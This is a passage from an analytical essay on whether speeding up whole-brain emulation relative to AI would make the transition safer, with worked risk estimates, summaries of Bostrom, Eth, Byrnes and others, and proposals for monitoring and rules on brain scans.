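The memo assumes that T is 12 and Δ is 0.3. The chance is then highest when h is 1/12, at about 0.9%, and djbinder lowers it to 0.3% because a real halt is unlikely to have exactly that risk of collapse. The memo also gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would allow a halt. If both hold, having emulations in time would reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is

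0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three chances in a million for $100 million. The first $10 million would do half as much good as the full $100 million, so a small programme could still be worthwhile.

The two 10% figures are guesses, and the 12-month timetable assumes that human-level AI already exists and that emulation researchers are allowed to use it during the halt. If governments stopped AI before it reached that level, emulation might take 25 years. To shorten that by the same proportion, $100 million would have to save seven and a half months, which seems possible in a field that spends only tens of millions of dollars a year, by the memo's estimate. If the halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the time saved would allow emulation to arrive before the collapse, when it otherwise wouldn't, in about 0.9% of cases, compared with 0.1% on the memo's shorter timetable. The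 memo may therefore undervalue early research if the halt comes soon, though such a halt would have only about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years.

Whether emulation would then arrive gradually depends on what the halt restricts. If governments ban the training of more powerful AI but don't restrict chip factories, computing keeps getting cheaper while neuroscientists work. The ban might also free some data centres for emulation, though today's chips would wear out long before a human emulation was ready to run on them.

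A limit on the chips themselves would have a larger effect. If governments froze the world's AI hardware at the 40 million H100 equivalents that djbinder expects by the end of 2026, and allowed owners only to replace broken chips, the world could run 2,000 emulations, and a project with 1% of the hardware could run 20. A surprise breakthrough in cell modelling would then be much less dangerous, because the first project couldn't quickly assemble a large workforce. If the limit were strict enough, computing would become the last technology to mature, which is the order Hanson prefers.

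The freeze would restrict processing much more than memory. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, 25 years of normal progress would let a dollar buy more than 5,000 times as much arithmetic but only about nine times as much memory. If memory remains the main cost, $1 billion would pay for about two emulations with a freeze and 17 without one, too few in either case to make an army. The freeze would make a large difference only if engineers had found a much more compact way to store synapses.

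Inspectors at large data centres would also help warn governments of an emulation project. An emulation that needs 20,000 linked chips looks much like an AI project from the outside, so the inspectors would find it. Governments could then require animal tests, or templates from several countries, before allowing anyone to run a human emulation.

The danger would return if the halt ended abruptly. If governments had licensed chips without limiting their number, a surplus would become available as soon as they stopped enforcing the rules. If they had closed the factories instead, the surplus would grow slowly because rebuilding would take years. Emulated researchers could also undermine the halt by secretly working on AI. According to one argument in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an emulation that is changed and improved enough becomes a brain-inspired AI. A treaty that allowed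 emulation would therefore have to limit how much owners could modify their emulations.

### The second transition

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses whether emulation should come first. His main argument, as Eth summarises it, is that AI designed from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because it doesn't have to keep the structure of a brain. A world that develops emulation first must therefore survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI, while one that develops AI first faces only one, because the more powerful technology is already there when emulation arrives.

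Let p be the risk of disaster when emulations arrive, q the risk from AI if humans develop it without them, and r the risk from AI if emulations come first. The total risk with emulation first is p + (1 − p)r, and with AI first it is q. Emulation first is safer only if

r < (q − p) / (1 − p)

The order in which the emulation technologies mature affects p. The table shows how much emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to offset their own risk, using illustrative values of 5% if emulation arrives gradually and 15% if it arrives suddenly.

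| Risk from AI without emulations | Reduction needed after a gradual arrival | Reduction needed after a sudden arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 21% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | Impossible |

Someone who thinks AI will probably be disastrous should want emulation to come first, almost regardless of the order in which its technologies mature. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 20% should want emulation first only if it arrives gradually, or if emulated researchers are very good at making AI safe. 80,000 Hours similarly says that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the work makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

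The chance that emulation arrives before human-level AI limits how much the order can matter overall. If that chance is one in twenty, lowering emulation's own risk from 15% to 5% reduces total risk by at most half a percentage point.

### The case for emulation first

Eth accepts that a second transition would follow and still prefers emulation first. AI developers have to work out how to give a machine any chosen set of values and how to specify human values, such as fairness, precisely enough for it to follow. An emulation of a decent person already has such values. Psychiatrists know something about recognising dangerous people, and small errors might do little harm because brains tolerate small disturbances. The memo's examples of drugs and genes count against the claim about small errors, at least for an emulation that has to stay stable for years.

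A bad emulation would also have less power than a bad superintelligence. Eth points out that billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over. But emulations could copy themselves and humans can't, so the comparison is reassuring only if computing power is too scarce to run many copies when emulation arrives. He also expects emulations to improve themselves more slowly than AI would, because brains are messy and hard to redesign. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, the reading group's session on Bostrom's chapter, questions whether the emulation transition would be slower, since copying a finished design gives an unusual reason to expect a jump.

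Eth's main hope is that emulations would manage the second transition better than living humans would. Society could scan unusually clever and ethical people, run them fast, and have them work on AI safety. The emulations could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement, and more feedback on its behaviour, than living people could in the same time. He argues that if such a team couldn't make AI safe, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed.

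Bostrom describes a way to keep such a team trustworthy while its members become more intelligent. The project would test each enhancement on a few emulations first. The others would study these test subjects and approve the enhancement for everyone only if the subjects' motives hadn't changed. Moral objections might prevent these experiments, though, or give the lead to a country that ignored the objections.

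The team would also need time. Hanson's competitive economy would select emulations for profit rather than ethics, and Eth admits that firms under such pressure might neglect safety when they built AI. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* also argues that something more productive would replace emulations almost as soon as they existed. If that took a year, a team running at five times normal speed would have five years of thinking time to make AI safe. Brain-inspired AI might arrive soonest, because its designers could study a working emulation in detail. Eth considers it the most dangerous kind of AI, since it would be as messy as a brain but would not reliably have a person's compassion. He therefore supports speeding up emulation only if that makes emulation more likely to arrive first without making brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive before it.

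## Would speeding up one technology make the transition safer?

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom, who proposed it, assumes that people will eventually develop most technologies that are possible and useful, so funders and governments can influence the order in which technologies arrive more than which ones eventually exist. For example, a vaccine is worth more if it exists before anyone can turn the disease into a weapon. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Singularity Institute, apply the idea to AI in *Intelligence Explosion* and advise against speeding up AI itself.

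The idea leads to two different recommendations for emulation. If the transition is safest when computing comes last, funders should speed up scanning and cell modelling, or governments should slow computing. If the main danger is AI, funders should speed up emulation as a whole so that it arrives first. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) had the second aim, and explored whether much faster work on emulation could reduce the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims. The two aims can conflict, because research that makes emulation less sudden could also help people build dangerous AI.

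### What moving a date would change

Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, the computing for one emulation costs $1 million in 2040, scanning is good enough in 2050 and cell modelling in 2060. If computing prices halve every two years, $1 million will buy enough computing for about 1,000 copies when the first emulation arrives in 2060.

| Intervention | First emulation | Last technology | Copies per $1 million |
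|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2060 | Cell modelling | 1,000 |
| Scanning 5 years earlier | 2060 | Cell modelling | 1,000 |
| Cell modelling 5 years earlier | 2055 | Cell modelling | 180 |
| Cell modelling 15 years earlier | 2050 | Scanning | 32 |
| Scanning 11 and cell modelling 21 years earlier | 2040 | Computing | 1 |
| Computing 21 years later | 2061 | Computing | 1 |

Speeding up scanning alone doesn't help here, because everyone still has to wait for the cell models. It could make the transition more abrupt, since laboratories would have five more years to store human scans that were ready to run. Speeding up cell modelling reduces the surplus of computing power, and a large enough speedup lets the public see emulated animals while scanning catches up.

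Making computing the last technology to mature takes an enormous effort, and in the final two rows it matures last by only one year. Governments would need a much wider margin to prepare. A funder can realistically hope for a smaller surplus and perhaps a few more years of warning.

### Slowing computing

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom sorts the technologies needed for emulation by who pays for them. Computers have a mass market, and customers in games, virtual reality and medicine pay for technology that simulates bodies and surroundings. None of these industries needs encouragement from emulation researchers. Salamon calls hardware "hard to budge". No research foundation could noticeably speed up or slow down the chip industry.

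Governments could slow improvements in the price of processing power with taxes or limits on chip factories. At current rates, the processing power for an emulation at the electrophysiology level should cost $1 billion around 2041. To delay that until 2060, governments would have to cut the yearly improvement in price from 41% to about 17% for more than three decades. Even then, a sponsor with $100 billion could buy the processing power in the early 2030s.

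Governments might instead slow chip development because of AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on strategy, Bostrom thinks faster hardware is probably bad overall because it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. A larger hardware surplus also leaves less time to respond and gives small, less careful projects a better chance. Grace also reports a warning from Kenzi Amodei, who disagrees, that people at almost any time in history could have decided they had enough machines. The benefits people would lose by slowing computing are hard to predict, but so are the benefits of most other research, and nobody funds all of it.

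A funder does have some control over chips designed specially for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study of climate modelling in which custom chips cut costs 24- to 34-fold, a saving that would take nine or ten years of ordinary progress at today's rate. They expect such chips to be expensive to develop unless the chips have other uses, so a funder who wants computing to come last can decline to pay for them. But a rich project could develop them after the first emulation works. The cost of each copy would then fall suddenly, at a time when a gradual fall would be safer.

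### Paying for scanning

Research grants and specialist customers pay for most microscopy and image processing. Sandberg and Bostrom say this leaves both fields with less money and less reliable funding, and makes them depend on small groups.

Salamon points out that imaging can be automated, so money should bring scanning forward. How much sooner it arrives depends on what the money buys. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping, so tracing software will probably improve without help from people who care about emulation. A grant for cutting and staining tissue is more likely to pay for work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

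Private donors can make a mouse map cheaper, but they can't pay for a human one. The first human map would cost about $100 billion at the prices Schons gives, while the American programme to develop mapping methods has $150 million. A government or very large company will have to decide whether to fund a human map, and donors can influence that decision mainly by lowering the price. If cell modelling is likely to come last, donors would also be adding to the number of scans that can't be used for emulation until there is a breakthrough in cell modelling.

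### Paying for cell modelling

Cell modelling also depends on research grants. Salamon thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck and that funders could ease it by paying for more research. According to the roadmap, however, extra funding does little to advance understanding.

They can both be right, because some of the missing understanding is missing data. Nobody was responsible for collecting a complete set of measurements on the worm, and a funder could assign that job. One of the roadmap's milestones is a "complete inventory" of a small nervous system, which for the worm would include the electrical behaviour of its cells and synapses as well as its wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom also recommend the retina as a test case because it is easy to reach, fairly well understood, not too complex, and interesting to many other researchers.

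Drug companies might eventually pay as well. The roadmap predicts high demand for virtual test animals if they become realistic enough, because they would be quicker and cheaper to test on than live animals. Customers would insist on proof that a virtual animal reacts to a drug as a real one does. That would give the field better ways to check its models, which it badly needs after the argument over Eon's fly.

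Paying for data doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. The Foresight Institute reports that researchers have no consensus on the best path to emulation and don't know how much money or time each path would take. A large grant could fund ten years of the wrong measurements. Still, a moderate amount of money is most likely to affect the order in which the technologies mature if it is spent on cell modelling, which is also the research most likely to help people build AI.

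### Technologies that arrive together

Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. In Grace's summary, he thinks emulation is coupled with brain-inspired AI, and that this is probably bad. Eth, who also considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous kind, explains that Bostrom's argument could lead someone to promote AI designed from scratch even if they consider emulation safer, because pursuing emulation might produce brain-inspired AI by accident.

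In Grace's summary, the case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that humans can learn to control AI and who worry less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, and a world with many competing powers. It is also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, because a small speedup could then change which comes first.

People who worked on AI risk were drawn to emulation but worried that pursuing it was dangerous. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach more advanced AI. After a two-day workshop following the 2011 summit, Salamon and Muehlhauser reported that the group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up the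 technologies emulation needs.

*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the 2011 report, quotes its reasoning. The group treated timing as the most important tiebreaker. It reasoned that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and that having less time to prepare seemed to lower the chance of a good outcome. But the group gave the alternative, in which AI designed from scratch came first, only a 14% chance of success. According to the report, its method of collecting expert opinions had many shortcomings.

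Someone in the discussion asked whether the same reasoning counted against speeding up AI designed from scratch, and was told that it did. The participants also left open whether parts of emulation research could be worth speeding up, as some kinds of AI safety research might be.

Another participant doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation at all, arguing that someone who understands neurons is about as far from building it as someone who understands transistors is from building ordinary AI. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that brains show engineers how to connect them. This reply is convincing for a project that is mapping those connections anyway, because its engineers have a working mind to study, while engineers starting from transistors do not.

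The group's tiebreaker is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2011. If ordinary AI reaches human level within five to ten years, neuroscience can't bring superintelligence forward by much, but emulation can hardly come first either. Emulation research could matter mainly if today's AI stalls or governments halt it, and then a new idea from the brain could be what AI developers are missing. A funder who justifies the research by the possibility of a stall should therefore also take seriously the coupling between emulation research and AI.

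### Partial success as the main danger

Some critics go further than Bostrom and consider emulation research harmful by default. They accept that a finished emulation of a decent person might be worth its risks, but they object to the long period before anyone finishes one.

An emulation has to reproduce many things, including fast electrical signals, slow chemical changes, hundreds of cell types, and brain regions that are easy or hard to reach. These problems differ in difficulty, so researchers will solve some of them years before others. Each solution is a partial emulation, which can be useful even if it can't speak or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron could be enough to improve how an AI company's systems learn. AI companies have more money than neuroscientists and more practice in finding uses for such models. The critics point to the company Flourish, which reportedly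 has $500 million and employs a neuroscientist seeking the brain's "core algorithm".

Reproducing some of a brain's abilities probably takes much less accuracy than reproducing its owner's character. People with small brain abnormalities can be clever and dangerous. The critics therefore think that solving the whole problem would be very good, but solving 5% to 95% of it would be quite bad. They also think a project that makes progress will most likely stop in that range.

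They also reject three ways around the problem. A project could keep its results secret until the end, but it would need many specialists for many years, and people leave and talk. Researchers could leave out the slow changes through which neurons learn, but the emulation would be accurate for perhaps half a minute and couldn't form new ideas or lasting memories. Researchers could also use machine learning to fill in what they can't measure, but that would make the system more capable without making it much more human, because finding something that works is easier than finding what the brain does.

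Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and several organisations concerned with catastrophic risks, raised a related worry at a 2019 Carboncopies workshop. He imagined highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if making an emulation less human brought some other advantage. Competition would then reward owners for making less faithful copies.

The critics' argument is sound about timing, since partial results will surely come first, but less convincing about how useful those results will be to AI. They admit that AI seems to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, and explain this by how little neuroscience has achieved. That explanation may be right, but nobody has seen a large spill-over from neuroscience to AI, and the estimate of how bad 50% success would be is a guess.

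### Does emulation require understanding?

At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. Keith Wiley, who wrote the Carboncopies summary, suggests this is because emulation may depend less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on knowing how neurons work at a low level. Eth similarly says that emulation requires more understanding of details, while brain-inspired AI requires more understanding of concepts. A project that collected only details would help emulation much more than AI.

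The roadmap makes the same distinction but allows an exception. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and their learning rules, AI developers might use the result as a general learning system. Developers could then copy the mechanism without any theory of why it works.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that copying without understanding is possible. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that nobody can measure and simulate everything in a cell, so researchers must decide which details matter. To do that, they need observations of the brain and ideas about what each part is for and how it might do that job. By the time they understood a brain well enough to emulate it, they could build brain-like AI without emulating a person, and somebody probably would.

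Byrnes nevertheless wants faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because AI developers would learn different things from different parts of the brain. He thinks the cortex and some other regions run large learning algorithms, which are the main source of human intelligence. A wiring map of an adult cortex mostly records what those algorithms have learned and reveals little about how they learned it. Similarly, an engineer can't tell from a trained AI model's final settings which training method produced them.

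The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Some produce basic drives, including the social instincts from which Byrnes thinks morality grows. Wiring maps would be very useful there, because each circuit is different and researchers have studied few of them closely. He wants people to understand these drives before they understand the cortex. Otherwise, engineers will be able to build powerful learning systems without knowing how to give them anything like compassion. An emulation with a good cortex and faulty drives might also be as clever as the original person but lack what made that person safe.

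Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to policymakers in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They call existing maps of parts of the brain scientifically dazzling but of little use for guiding AI, because the maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. AI companies currently train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Marblestone and Payne think this changes how a model behaves but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged.

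Understanding the circuit that makes a mouse care for its young might not help an engineer whose AI learned from text. The knowledge would be most useful if future AI learned from rewards as animals do. Byrnes expects this because he thinks language models will reach a limit. But he admits they might not, in which case superhuman AI would come too soon for any of this research to matter.

Byrnes also hoped that early wiring maps would help emulation compete. If complete human maps already existed when researchers worked out how the cortex works, emulation might be only slightly behind brain-like AI, and a secret project might even have a few years with emulations alone. In 2023 he thought it "not crazy" to hope for human maps in the 2030s. A software engineer at a Princeton mapping laboratory replied that even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. This part of Byrnes's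 case now looks weak, given the likely cost of the first human map. His case for mapping the deep brain doesn't depend on early human maps, because animal maps could be useful too.

### Which research helps AI most?

Scanning and cell modelling seem to differ in how much they would help AI, but there are also large differences within each. The ratings below are judgements based on these arguments, since nobody has measured the effects.

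| Research | Why emulation needs it | Likely help to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting, staining and imaging tissue | To record the brain | Very little directly |
| Wiring maps of the cortex | To copy what a person has learned | Some, from the layout of circuits |
| Wiring maps of the deep brain | To copy a person's drives | Some, perhaps mostly for safety |
| Electrical behaviour of single cells | To run the model for seconds or minutes | Limited |
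| Recordings of living brains | To fit and test the models | Moderate, as training data and as clues to what circuits do |
| How synapses change during learning | To keep the emulation sane and able to remember | Possibly large |

Eth would add synapse-scale sensors that work inside a living brain to the technologies that favour emulation. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, but he also says they could reveal the architecture and function of neural circuits, which designers of brain-inspired AI want to know. Under his distinction between details and concepts, the sensors would supply both.

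The table suggests funding the learning rules last, because AI developers would then have the least time to use them before an emulation existed. But that would also make cell modelling the last technology to mature, with computers and perhaps human scans already available, which is the order Hanson fears most. Speeding up the learning rules would make the transition more gradual but also give AI companies more time to exploit them. Speeding up scanning is safer with respect to AI, but it didn't improve the order in the example above. This conflict is the main reason why speeding up whichever technology would otherwise come last is poor advice.

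### A grant that could go either way

Suppose a foundation can fund research that brings cell modelling forward from 2060 to 2055. All the probabilities here are invented. Without the grant, emulation has a 10% chance of arriving before human-level AI, and if it does, its own transition has a 15% risk of disaster. The grant lowers that risk to 13%, because the surplus of computing power is smaller, and raises the chance that emulation comes first to 12%. The risk of disaster from all causes is five percentage points lower if emulation comes first than if AI does.

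The cost depends on s, the chance that the research leads to brain-inspired AI which nobody would otherwise have built in time to matter. If that happens, the risk of disaster rises by ten percentage points. The approximate net benefit of the grant, in percentage points, is

0.10 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 − s × 10 = 0.3 − 10s

The grant reduces risk if s is below 3% and increases it if s is higher. On net, it lowers risk by 0.2 points when s is 1% and raises it by 0.7 points when s is 10%. The table shows how the 3% threshold changes with the other assumptions.

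| Assumption | Benefit before spill-over, percentage points | Largest acceptable chance of spill-over |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with scanning ready in 2050 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Emulation has a 50% chance of coming first, rising to 52% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Emulation first is 20 points safer instead of 5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Scanning is ready in 2059, so the public gets four years of animal emulations | 0.5 | 5% |
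| Scanning is ready in 2065, so the date of emulation doesn't change | 0.1 | 1% |

In the fourth row, the grant moves the first emulation by only one year, from 2060 to 2059, but it makes scanning the last technology to mature. The assumption here is that four years of watching emulated animals lowers emulation's own risk by five points instead of two. In the last row, scanning would have come last even without the grant. The grant adds five years of warning to the five that people would already have had, and the assumed benefit of the added years is one point. The possible harm is the same in every row, because AI developers can use a discovery about neurons whether or not a scanner is ready.

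So far, the example assumes that the grant succeeds. Suppose it has a 30% chance of bringing cell modelling forward by five years, a 60% chance of producing partial results that help only AI, and a 10% chance of producing nothing. The benefit falls to 0.09 points, while AI developers still get something they can use in 90% of cases. The threshold drops from 3% to 1%. This illustrates the critics' point about partial success, and it makes the grant hard to justify unless the results are of very little use to AI.

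Nobody knows s precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1% or 3%. But a foundation can choose research for which s is likely to be low, such as work on better staining and imaging, or studies of the retina. The retina studies test whether a scan can reveal how tissue works, and they reveal little about how the brain learns. A large programme on learning in the cortex is much harder to defend as a way of making emulation safer, though its medical benefits may justify it.

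### Policies that work in any order

80,000 Hours are unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall, but reasonably confident that research on how to govern it could be important. They know of nobody studying full time whether people should work on emulation at all. Some policies would help whichever technology matured last, and most of them would do little to help AI developers.

A small monitoring group could track progress. In the invented example, suppose monitoring lowers emulation's own risk by one point. With a 10% chance that emulation comes first, the benefit is 0.1 points. This is a third of the benefit from a successful grant, but monitoring has almost no spill-over, so it is the better choice if s is above 2%.

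The group shouldn't wait for the first emulated worm, because in the most sudden scenario a human emulation might follow soon after. The roadmap lists earlier milestones, and the table below starts with two of them. The responses are suggestions.

| Milestone | What it would mean | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers infer every important property of a piece of tissue from its scan | Cell modelling is nearly solved for that tissue | Count the human scans and suitable microscopes in the world |
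| An automated system turns tissue into a working model with little human help | The main task left may be to scale up | License scans of whole human brains |
| An emulated snail or insect keeps a response that researchers taught the original | Memory can survive the process | Decide who may be a template and what rights copies have |
| Researchers emulate a mouse | The method works on mammals | Inspect large data centres and restrict human trials |

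Governments would need to agree on most of these responses in advance. If they began negotiating only when researchers announced an automated system, they could have too little time, because stored scans and spare computers might already be available. Monitoring would have to cover equipment purchases as well as published research, because a company could keep its results secret.

Rules on stored scans would disrupt little if introduced now, because nobody has a scan of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution. A law could require the donor's explicit consent before anyone runs a scan as an emulation, and could forbid any one organisation from holding most of the usable scans. To avoid burdening medical research, it could apply only to samples larger than a cubic centimetre. A cubic centimetre is a thousand times the size of the largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped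 in detail, but less than a thousandth of a brain. Such rules would protect the people scanned whichever technology matures last, but they matter most if that is cell modelling. They would do little against a government that scanned its own loyal officers in secret.

Secure computing would make it harder to steal either emulations or the machines that run them. Owners of AI models also want protection from theft, so they already pay for part of the work. Secure computing would help most when there is a surplus of computers to steal, but it would be useful whatever order the technologies mature in. It can also protect a bad owner from inspectors, so governments would have to combine it with some right to check what large data centres are running.

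A foundation that still wants to influence the order could wait for the results of the zebrafish test described earlier. If the test succeeds, grants for cell modelling would probably do little to change the date of emulation, but their results could still help AI developers. If it fails, the case for speeding up cell modelling becomes stronger, and the reasons for the failure should show which measurements to fund. Waiting a few years would do little harm if human emulation is still decades away, whereas nobody can take back a discovery about how brains learn once AI companies have it.
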